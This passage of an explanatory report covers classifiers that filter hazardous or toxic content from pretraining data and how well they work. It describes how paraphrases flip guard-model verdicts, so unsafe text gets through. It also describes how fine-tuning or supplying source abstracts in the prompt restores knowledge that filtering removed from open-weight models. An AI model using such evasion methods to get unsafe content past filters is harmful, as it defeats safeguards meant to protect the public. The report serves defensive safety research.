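The updates that training makes to a model's weights may explain this. Kazdan and colleagues computed the update that each of 1,000 documents would cause and compared it with the update from a translation of that document. In weak models, the two were often no more alike than the updates from unrelated English documents, because the language of the text dominated the update. In stronger models, they were consistently more alike. The researchers tested translations and surface noise such as scrambled letters, but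 not paraphrases, so it is plausible but not shown that the same pattern holds for reworded text. If it does, a document that a filter misses because of its wording would matter more as models improve.

### From short questions to long documents

All the training experiments used short texts and repeated them. The model in the small-dose experiment was trained on a version of each mystery 40 times, and OLMo was trained on each invented fact ten times. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports that models memorize a sequence word for word only after repeated exposure. A web page may appear only once in pretraining, although other pages can repeat its information.

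Length also matters, because the 52-word duck question contains everything needed to answer it, and a careful paraphrase keeps all of that information. Sensitive technical knowledge can be spread over several long documents, and a version reworded for general readers may drop the quantities or steps that made the original useful. The benchmark results can't show how much a model would learn from such a version.

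Forgetting also affects how much the missed documents add up to. Chang and colleagues measured the share of a gain that remains t steps after its peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct ending. R starts at 1 and falls as the model trains on other text, and a value of 0 means the gain is gone. A filter that removes most documents on a subject leaves longer gaps between the ones it misses. If the subject is obscure, the model might forget each missed document before it trains on the next, so even an imperfect filter could work fairly well. But if many people explain the subject in their own words, the missed documents would come often enough for the knowledge to build up.

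## How does a semantic classifier work, and what does it miss?

A semantic classifier can catch a reworded document because it has learned from many examples, or from a written definition, what texts on a subject have in common. Developers use four main designs. They differ in how much a word's context affects the score, and the compute they need varies widely.

### Four ways to score a text

The simplest design is the word-count classifier, which developers usually build with fastText, an open-source program from Meta. Training raises the weights of words and bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) that are common in the labelled target texts and lowers the rest. To score a new text, the classifier averages the weights of its m words and bigrams, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

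score = σ(b + (w₁ + … + wₘ) / m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose b is −4 and the weights in the original volcano paragraph average 6. The score is σ(2), or 0.88. The reworded paragraph contains none of the five words on the volcano list, but it keeps "throws ash" and gains "molten rock". If its weights average 3, it scores σ(−1), or 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 would miss it, but 0.2 would catch it. The design still depends partly on exact wording, because a phrase that never appeared in the training examples has no useful weight.

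A small neural encoder makes each word's contribution depend on its context. It splits the text into tokens and represents each as a list of numbers. Its layers repeatedly update each token's numbers using those of the tokens around it, so "rock" ends up with different numbers in "molten rock" and "rock concert". The classifier combines these lists into one, h, for the whole text, and a final layer converts h into the probability of a yes, σ(w · h + b). O'Brien and colleagues ran an encoder of this kind, ModernBERT-Large, on the texts their keyword filter matched.

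In the prompted design, a large language model receives a written definition of the target content, followed by the document, and gives a verdict. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from 0, for text suitable for children, to 5, for overtly harmful text, and asked for a brief reason with each score. A developer can change the target by editing the definition, without labelling new examples. But a prompt that works with one model may not work with another. When Mendu and colleagues gave the same prompt to different models, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% and Gemma 2 27B found 23%.

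The last design compares how well two language models predict a text. A developer trains one on general text and the other on a collection of target texts. The score is the average difference between their log probabilities:

score = (1/T) × Σ [log p_target(xₜ) − log p_general(xₜ)]

Here xₜ is the t-th of the document's T tokens, and each p is the probability that a model gave to that token after processing the ones before it. If the target model gives a token a probability of 0.15 and the general model gives it 0.10, that token adds log 1.5, or about 0.41. Without the subtraction, any text made of common phrases would score high, because both models give such phrases high probabilities. The developer doesn't have to define the target subject, but does need enough target text to train on. The models learn style along with subject, so if all the target texts are research papers, unrelated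 papers may score too high, and a chatty explanation of the target subject may score too low.

### What it costs to score a whole corpus

A language model with N parameters uses roughly 2N arithmetic operations to process a token, and training a model with P parameters takes roughly 6P per token. Scoring a corpus once with the first model therefore takes about N/(3P) of the compute needed to train the second on it in a single run. The table applies this rule to training a model with 7 billion parameters.

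| Design | Example | Operations per token | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-and-bigram classifier | 100 numbers for each word or bigram | a few hundred | close to zero |
| Small encoder | 137 million parameters | 0.27 billion | 0.7% |
| Two-model comparison | 137 million parameters each | 0.55 billion | 1.3% |
| Prompted large model | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 33% |

The last row leaves out the written definition, which the model must also process. The definition that Maini and colleagues used runs to several hundred words, longer than many web pages, although software can process a repeated prompt once and reuse the result. They ran a judge with 7 billion parameters over the pretraining data for a model with 1.7 billion. By the same rule, scoring each token took about 1.4 times as much compute as training on it once. The same judge would add a smaller share to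 the compute needed to train a much bigger model, but the amount it uses explains why developers often have a large model label only a sample.

Results from a related task suggest that a more expensive classifier isn't always more accurate. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that screen chatbot prompts and answers, including specialised models and general-purpose models given a prompt. The specialised Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, detected 95.8% of harmful answers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detected 95.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both had false-positive rates of 0.0%. Qwen3Guard cost $0.011 per 1,000 answers when it processed them in batches, and GPT-5.2 cost $0.95. At those rates, screening a billion texts would cost $11,000 with Qwen3Guard and $950,000 with GPT-5.2, and long web pages would cost more. *BELLS-O* left out borderline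 cases, so both systems might do worse on ordinary web text.

### Two classifiers for web pages

Maini and colleagues combined a small encoder with a prompted model. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages on the 0-to-5 scale, and the team trained an encoder with 137 million parameters on those scores. Because most web pages score 0, they added 9,000 examples from sources with much more abuse, such as the forum 4chan, and gave errors on unsafe pages extra weight in training. The prompted model, Qwen 2.5-7B, scored the same pages separately, and the final score was the higher of the two.

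This table shows recall on held-out pages, measured against GPT-4o-mini's scores. Llama Guard is a Meta model for screening chatbot conversations, and developers have used the profanity checker on an earlier corpus, the Pile.

| Classifier | Recall for scores of 1 or more | Recall for scores of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | 10% | 26% |
| Small encoder | 77% | 68% |
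| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the last two | 95% | 75% |

Taking the higher score raises recall because the two classifiers miss different pages. It also combines their false alarms, so it overrated more of the safe pages than the encoder did alone. The researchers accepted this because they wanted as little unsafe text as possible in their cleanest training set. The combined score was still too low for a quarter of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated 3 or more.

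A classifier that processes words in context can still raise a false alarm because of a few alarming words, or for no obvious reason. LLaMA 3.1-8B, one of the smaller models that the team tried, gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses. The article opened with a joke about the Sun as a glowing ball of radiation, and the model's stated reason was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a score of 3 for illegal activity.

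HarmFormer, from Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft, is a single encoder with 149 million parameters. It was designed to separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. The model has five outputs, one for each kind of harm, and each output labels the page safe, topical or toxic. A history of riots is topical, for example, while a page that encourages a riot is toxic. The team trained HarmFormer on 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled. On held-out pages with the same kind of labels, its precision for toxic content was 88% and its recall 81%, but the results varied greatly by subject:

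| Kind of harm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% | 0.91 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 88% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 75% | 0.76 |
| Ideological harm | 64% | 57% | 0.61 |
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% | 0.51 |

Most of the false positives were news reports that quoted or described hateful statements without endorsing them. GPT-4o made the same mistake in its labels, which was part of the problem.

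Both sets of results measure how closely a small classifier matches its teacher model, so a developer still has to check the teacher's accuracy. GPT-4o missed about a fifth of what experts considered toxic, so HarmFormer might find only about 64% of what the experts would remove (81% of 79%), plus any pages it caught that GPT-4o missed.

### Why many paraphrases no longer get through

An encoder or large language model is trained on a large amount of ordinary text before it is used as a classifier. Phrases that occur in similar contexts, such as "magma" and "molten rock", tend to have similar internal representations after this training. So even if the labelled examples contain only "magma", the classifier can give a high score to a page that says "molten rock".

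Training on rewritten copies strengthens the effect. The developer has a language model rewrite a labelled document in several ways, checks that the meaning is unchanged, and gives every copy the original's label. If half the volcano texts in the training set avoid the word "magma", the classifier can't score them correctly by relying on that word and has to use what the copies share, such as the sequence of pressure, cracking and escaping rock. Even fastText benefits, because it also learns weights for "molten rock" and "melted stone".

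The rewriting model can also leave traces that a classifier detects. Waibl and colleagues found that a small model from the company Mistral scored a suspiciously high 97% on an early version of their benchmark, in which another Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts. After a different model paraphrased those 380 prompts, the score fell to 94%, while other systems' scores barely changed. The researchers think the first model had detected patterns in the other Mistral model's writing. For a training filter, the obvious precaution is to rewrite harmless documents as well as target ones, so that the rewriter's style doesn't predict the label.

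### When the score changes with the wording

The best measurements of how paraphrasing affects a classifier come from guard models, which screen a deployed chatbot's prompts and answers. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested three families of guard models in two sizes each. In one example, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations," only 41%.

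For the main test, a language model paraphrased a large set of answers and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have changed the meaning. The researchers divided the original answers into three bands by safety score: clearly unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and clearly safe (0.75 or more). The flip rate is the share of answers with at least one paraphrase that scored on the other side of 0.5 and so received the opposite label.

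Rewording changed the label on clearly safe answers less than 1% of the time in every model, but it changed the label on clearly unsafe answers between 36% and 75% of the time. The second kind of error is more worrying for a filter, because an ordinary rewording can get unsafe text through.

To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard model to give all the paraphrases of an answer the same score. For n paraphrases with scores pᵢ and a common target p̂, training minimises the average distance:

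loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

This needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters. When the researchers used the mean score, flips became rare partly because the models drifted towards labelling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. Basing the target on the spread of the scores worked better. If a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile, near the less safe majority. If a few looked much less safe, it was the 75th percentile, and otherwise it was slightly below the middle.

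The table shows the results of that method. The average flip rate weights the three bands equally, and accuracy comes from a separate set of answers that people had labelled.

| Guard model | Average flip rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
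| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Flip rates fell by 58% on average. For clearly unsafe answers, the average flip rate fell from about 50% to 10% among the larger models and from about 55% to 7% among the smaller ones. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. After training, the smaller version of ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate of all, yet it still misclassified half of the labelled answers.

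The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. The flip rate for clearly unsafe answers fell from 58% to 37% for the larger Llama Guard and from 20% to 17% for the larger Granite Guardian. But the rate for clearly safe answers rose from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian. A training filter with the same problem would remove more harmless text written in unusual styles.

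These numbers are indirect evidence about training filters. A guard model usually scores a short answer, in which one changed phrase is a large part of the text, while a web page gives a classifier many more clues. The flip rate also counts the worst of several paraphrases, and the small model that wrote them may have changed some meanings. The exact percentages probably don't apply to training filters, but the guard models are language models trained on labelled text, so a filter built the same way is probably vulnerable too. Someone looking for low-scoring wording would presumably find more misses than these ordinary paraphrases revealed.

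### Unfamiliar texts, disputed definitions and scattered facts

A classifier is most reliable on texts like the ones it was trained on. HarmFormer's F1 for toxic content was 0.85 on web pages but fell to 0.73 on a set of short texts that OpenAI collected to test moderation systems. The whole loss came from precision, which dropped from 88% to 64%, while recall was slightly higher. Part of the drop may reflect OpenAI's different definitions. Training on new labels can fix this kind of failure. HateBERT, an encoder made for detecting hate speech, scored 0.39 on the web pages that Mendu and colleagues used, and 0.81 after they trained it on their own labels.

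A new language can be harder for a classifier than a new genre. The team trained HarmFormer only on English pages and left other languages for later work. In the experiments on leaked test questions, only the multilingual embedding model reliably recognised Chinese translations. A multilingual encoder is therefore a sensible choice for a multilingual corpus, but it needs testing in each language. The one Maini and colleagues tried had the highest recall of their five encoders for scores of 1 or more, at 92%, but their test pages came from an English corpus, so the result doesn't measure its recall in other languages.

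Some apparent errors are disagreements about what the filter is for. On the scale that Maini and colleagues used, a page gets 1 point for mild swearing and 2 for mild financial advice without a disclaimer. The profanity checker's recall was 3% partly because it wasn't designed to find financial advice. The experts who labelled the test pages for Mendu and colleagues had at least five years' experience and shared guidelines, but their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When people disagree this much, a classifier can't satisfy everyone's standard, and a higher score may only mean that it has learned one group's habits. The same researchers also point out that a page recommending head massages could offend readers in cultures that regard the head as sacred.

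Other misses happen because a filter scores each document separately. Suppose a conservation group wants a model not to learn where a rare orchid grows. One page describes the soil the orchid needs, a geological map shows three valleys with that soil, and a hiking blog mentions orchids above a waterfall in one of them. None of these pages reveals the location on its own, and a careful human reader would approve all three. A model trained on them might still infer the location. The developer could widen the filter's target to cover soil maps and hiking blogs, but precision would fall sharply.

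The accuracy figures above can't show this problem, because the labels also apply to one page at a time. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of it in their own filter. They trained the filter to find text that contains medical knowledge, but they wanted to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. The two mostly overlap, but the filter would miss a passage that makes a model better at medicine without having any medical content.

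### Short passages in long documents

A semantic classifier can miss a few target sentences in a long document with thousands of harmless words. Encoders also have a length limit. The one in *Safety Pretraining* takes 512 tokens at a time. HarmFormer takes 1,024, and raising its limit from 512 improved its F1 from 0.83 to 0.85.

The usual remedy is to split the document into chunks, score each one, and combine the scores. Suppose one chunk out of 20 is on target and scores 0.95, while the others score 0.02. The average is 0.07, which looks harmless. The maximum is 0.95, so Maini and colleagues used the maximum for their encoders. But every extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag this share of harmless documents with m chunks:

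1 − (1 − 0.01)^m

For 20 chunks, that is 18%. The developer must then either keep the target passage or delete 19 harmless chunks along with it.

Short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, some of which happened to contain a sentence or two of French. Researchers could still get basic French out of the model.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

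In a January 2026 study, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. Their training corpus was an educational selection of web pages. Their document classifier labelled 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so removing the pages would discard as much non-medical text as medical text. It would also leave a lot of medical text in the corpus, because only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens. Some 40% were up to a tenth medical, and 37% were more than a tenth medical.

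Labelling tokens by hand would be very slow, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They took one that others had built for Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled tokens in four steps:

1. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another decided whether the description was medical. After the researchers discarded unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.
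2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at least four standard deviations above their average.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature at all.
4. They repeated the third step until no more labels changed.

The last two steps capture whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" is distinctively medical, but the filter should remove the whole instruction.

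Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It combines two small language models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards, so that the words on both sides of a token affect its score. Those words can show, for example, whether "virus" is meant in the medical or the computer security sense. A pair with 122 million parameters in total reached an F1 of 0.88 on web pages, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million. The researchers used a larger pair, which reached 0.89, as their filter.

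They then tried two ways of filtering. With masking, the model still processes the medical tokens as context, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log p(xₜ), where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other

Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the original word. Removal takes out more of the target but leaves gaps in the sentences.

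Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as each filtered one. The filters became more effective as the models grew, and token filtering was more effective than document filtering at every size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering.

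For models with 521 million parameters, the researchers also varied the threshold so that the filter removed from 3% to 50% of tokens. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering consistently harmed biology prediction less.

That measure may slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers used the same labelling procedure to remove non-medical tokens from their medical test texts, so any kind of medical writing the procedure misses would be missing from both the filter and the test. Exam questions and free answers don't have this weakness, although only the largest models were good enough to test on them. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did not do noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine, and token filtering made them slightly worse at biology.

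The two kinds of filter differed more clearly in open-ended answers to common health questions. The model trained on document-filtered text often gave partly sensible answers, while the models trained with token filtering rarely did. One token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The exact fall in correct answers under token filtering is uncertain, because the paper reports it as tenfold in the text and up to twentyfold in a chart caption.

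The researchers also fine-tuned the models on medical papers to see how quickly the knowledge came back. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, masking took 3 times as much, and removal took 13 times as much. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining to recover the knowledge, and the amount needed fell fastest for RMU.

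After training on example refusals, the model trained on data with medical tokens filtered out refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text to decide when to refuse. Consistent with this, small token-filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different parts of the removed subject.

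Token filtering also works with labels that take less work to produce. When the researchers labelled whole sentences or documents and gave each token the label of the text it came from, the resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse filters. Timing mattered more than label detail, since in models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

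These results cover only medicine, a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary, and models far smaller than those companies deploy. The researchers warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

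## Which kind of filter changes the trained model more?

Two studies have compared filters by training models from scratch on differently filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues found that a keyword filter and a two-stage filter reduced hazardous knowledge by almost the same amount. Chen and colleagues started with a small semantic classifier and tried adding either a much larger one or a list of names. Adding the larger classifier removed the filter's benefit, even though that classifier had scored best on labelled documents. Neither study can rank the two kinds of filter in general, but both show that a filter's effect depends heavily on which documents a second stage lets back in.

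### A word list and a classifier from the same papers

O'Brien and colleagues built both of their filters from 24,453 biology papers that the creators of WMDP had collected. These include the papers that the WMDP-Bio questions are based on. A second collection of 66,360 papers on general biology supplied harmless examples.

The keyword filter's 6,178 terms came from 15,231 of the target papers. Used alone, the filter removes every document that contains two or more of these terms. In the two-stage version, the encoder ModernBERT-Large then decides which of those documents to remove.

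The team trained the encoder on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them on target. Most were papers, or papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The team expected a classifier trained only on these to perform poorly on ordinary web pages, so it took about 75,000 pages that the keyword filter had flagged in the web corpus, labelled them with Llama 3.3 70B, and divided them between the training and test sets. Llama labelled about 11% of the pages as on target, close to the earlier estimate of one in nine.

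The second stage was still strict. At the main threshold of 0.0105, a document stays only if the classifier gives every part of it at least a 98.95% chance of being harmless. At that threshold, the two-stage filter removed 4.96% of annealing documents, more than half of the 9.36% that the keyword filter flagged. A random sample of the removed documents includes an article about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia page on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting C# code.

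Building the two-stage filter and using it throughout added 0.83% to the training computation. Using keywords alone in pretraining and both stages in annealing added 0.61% in total. These percentages would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same corpus, because training would take more computation but filtering would not.

### Five models and two tests

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Each run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. The pretraining data was English web text. Half of the annealing data was also web text, and almost a quarter was scientific papers. The researchers chose this mix partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score, because a filter's effect is hard to measure when that score is already low.

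A model can often guess the answer to a WMDP-Bio question from the options alone, which weakens the benchmark as a test of knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the options. The team removed the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, which left 868.

It also used a second format, called cloze, in which the model never receives the list of options. For each possible answer, the researchers calculated the average log probability that the model gave to its n tokens:

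score(answer) = (1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This test used the 1,076 questions that make sense without the options. Random guessing would score 25% in either format.

The table gives the results for each combination of filters. The last column averages four tests of general ability: MMLU; PIQA and HellaSwag, which test common sense; and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

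| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of the two | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Two-stage | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |

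Every combination of filters had a large effect. The unfiltered model averaged 14.66 points above chance. Keyword filtering alone cut that margin by 67%, to 4.90 points, and two-stage filtering throughout cut it by 62%, to 5.50 points.

How much filtering lowers the score depends on which questions are included. On the full WMDP-Bio test, which includes questions that are easy to guess, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the model trained on data filtered by keywords alone scored 39.9%. Keyword filtering therefore reduced the margin above chance by 46%.

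Less practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain why filtered models score lower than the unfiltered one. When the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, both scores rose by about two points, so the gap stayed about the same.

### Can gaps this small rank the filters?

The four filtered models' averages differ by at most 1.07 points. A score near 35% on 868 questions has a standard error of

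√(0.35 × 0.65 / 868) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

For the cloze test, the standard error is about 1.3 points. The average of the two tests therefore has a standard error of at least 1 point, and somewhat more because many questions appear in both. The spread between the filters is about as large as the uncertainty in one model's score, while the gap between filtered and unfiltered models is 9 or 10 points.

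That calculation covers only the choice of questions. Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, for instance because they process the documents in a different order. O'Brien and colleagues list one model for each combination, which leaves no way to measure this variation. Their reported scores also differ slightly between tables. The keyword-only model scores 35.37% on the multiple-choice test in one table and 34.68% in another, and the unfiltered model scores 42.97%, 43.20% or 43.55%.

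The team tried both filters in both pretraining and annealing, so the filters can be compared at one stage by averaging over the other. In annealing, the two models with keywords alone average 30.4%, as do the two with a two-stage filter. In pretraining, keywords alone are ahead by 0.6 points, well within the error.

Which filter produces lower scores also depends on the test format. Two-stage annealing produced multiple-choice scores about 1.4 points lower than keyword-only annealing, but cloze scores about 1.4 points higher.

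Scores on both tests may also be close to the lowest useful level. All four filtered models score within two points of chance on the cloze test. A filter that removed barely enough text to produce that result would lead to the same score as one that removed far more.

The filtered models score between 34% and 37% on the multiple-choice questions, but some of their remaining margin above chance is probably guesswork, so the scores may leave less room for a further drop than they seem to. The team removed only the questions that all three guessing models got right. Based on the published percentages, those models would still score between 27% and 34% on the remaining questions without reading them, though they are much larger than the filtered models and may guess better.

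One of the team's failed experiments supports this suspicion. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with false information, then mixed the results into the annealing data to try to make the model's lack of knowledge more durable. Instead, the false texts often raised the test scores. The researchers think that exposure to biological language may have helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Since false texts can raise the scores, a one-point difference between two filters is weak evidence about the models' knowledge.

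### The documents that replaced the removed ones

The comparison reflects differences in both which documents were removed and what replaced them. When the two-stage filter removed an annealing document, the team replaced it with one that the keyword filter had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the proportion of scientific writing roughly constant. For the keyword-only model, the team instead repeated some of the remaining data to make up the missing tokens.

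Two-stage annealing kept about 3.9 million documents that keywords alone would have removed, nearly half of all those flagged, and then added more of the same kind. If many of these documents had taught the facts tested by WMDP-Bio, the models trained on them should have scored clearly higher, but their average was no higher. The classifier therefore seems to have correctly cleared most of them, at least as far as WMDP-Bio can measure.

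The second stage roughly halved the number of annealing documents removed, with no measurable loss of protection, which is the study's best argument for using it. It is less clear whether keeping those extra documents made the model better at anything else. The two models with two-stage annealing have the highest general averages, but LAMBADA accounts for most of their lead over the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another. With the second table's scores, its general average rises to 57.3%, about the same as the averages of the two-stage models.

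MMLU scores give a slightly better hint. The models with keyword-only annealing scored about 43.2%, while those with two-stage annealing scored 43.9% and 44.8%. A small loss is plausible because MMLU includes biology and medicine. But the unfiltered model's MMLU score varies by 0.8 points between tables, so this evidence is weak.

A more lenient filter would be a better test of how much text a developer has to remove. The team trained a model with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, which removed less than half as many annealing documents, but they did not include this model in the results table. They have released it, so others can run the comparison.

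### What the 98% recall covers

Even the two-stage filter can remove only what the word list flags, so the list's recall limits both filters. O'Brien and colleagues measured this recall at 98.21% and concluded that the filter probably caught the vast majority of target documents. Their test set gives little support for applying that conclusion to the whole web.

The set contained 10,809 target documents of three kinds:

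| Kind of target document | Number | Why the list was likely to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 2,444 | They came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms |
| Rewritten papers | 7,338 | The instructions for articles and lectures told the language model to keep all technical terms |
| Web pages | 1,027 | The team chose them from pages that the list had already flagged |

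Adding the web pages to the test set raised the measured recall without testing the list, because a page had to match the list to enter the sample. Without the pages, the test set had 9,782 target documents and recall was 98.02%, which means about 194 misses. With them, recall rose to 98.21%, but there were still about 194 misses, so the list must have matched every web page.

The test does not show how many target pages contain fewer than two listed terms. The keyword filter passed 91.58% of the pretraining corpus, or about 375 million documents, and the team did not label a sample of them.

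A rough calculation shows how much the target documents that the list missed could lower its recall. Suppose that the 0.94% of documents removed at the 0.5 threshold, about 3.9 million, were all on target, and that the list flagged no other target documents. Its recall would then be 99% if one in 10,000 unflagged documents was also on target, 91% if one in 1,000 was, and 51% if one in 100 was. Someone sampling a few hundred unflagged documents could easily miss the difference between the first two rates.

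The researchers also argue from the trained models' scores. If the filters had missed much of the target content, the models should have learned it, yet their scores fell almost to chance. This is better evidence than the test set because it reflects the real corpus. But the test questions and the blocklist came from the same collection of papers, so the test mostly covers facts that specialists express in the blocklist's vocabulary. A plain-language page might teach something useful that WMDP-Bio doesn't cover, and neither the filter nor the test would detect it.

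### Does the effect survive after release?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can try to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning their models on the target papers for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one.

For comparison, the team gave the unfiltered model extra training, called circuit breaking, that scrambles its internal activity when it processes target texts. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the cloze test. Under fine-tuning, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the new training data was ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Fine-tuning evidently restores suppressed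 knowledge more easily than it teaches knowledge the model never learned.

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to obtain than extra steps, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of target papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the relevant abstract.

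By autumn 2026, O'Brien thought the paper was too optimistic and that the researchers had been mistaken in 2025 to think this weakness might not matter much. They had reasoned that a person who could find the right document could simply read it. O'Brien said he had been thinking of the chatbots of summer 2025, which added little for people who already had the relevant material. Newer systems can do much more with that material. O'Brien can program, for example, but AI agents that run his experiments still help him a great deal. He now thinks the paper should have stressed that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and he worries that companies treat it as sufficient.

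He reassessed the value of the result, but the measurements are still valid. His reassessment applies equally to both kinds of filter, because a better classifier can't stop a user from giving the model a document later.

### Six detection methods at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues began by comparing ways to detect CBRN content. They tried six:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
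- Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with a written policy
- a comparison of how well two language models predict a text, with the specialised model fine-tuned on harmful documents
- the same comparison, with harmful documents in the specialised model's prompt instead
- a fastText classifier
- a keyword filter that measures the density of listed names

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the filters on, so they had language models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents. A version of the same model without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The prompted classifier scored an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned one came second with 0.94. The researchers didn't score the name list this way because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful content.

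Because of the prompted classifier's cost, the small one did the main scan. The team then trained models on data from three filters: the small classifier alone, the small classifier followed by the prompted one, and the small classifier alongside the name list. It measured each filter's effect as a share of the unfiltered model's margin above chance:

relative score = (accuracy with filter − 25%) / (accuracy without filter − 25%)

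A relative score of 1 means that the filter changed nothing, and 0 means that the model is reduced to guessing. For the small classifier alone, the calculation is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore removed a third of the margin, although the raw accuracy fell by only about 9% of its original value.

The researchers report an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each accuracy. If these are independent standard errors, the cut is about 33%, plus or minus 5 or 6 percentage points. The figure comes from one of several thresholds the team tried, 0.939, and choosing a good threshold from the results can make a filter look slightly better than it is. At that threshold, the filter caused no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

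Adding the name list did not consistently improve the results. The researchers suggest that the small classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names. The experiment included no model trained on data filtered with the name list alone, so it tested only what a keyword filter adds to a semantic classifier.

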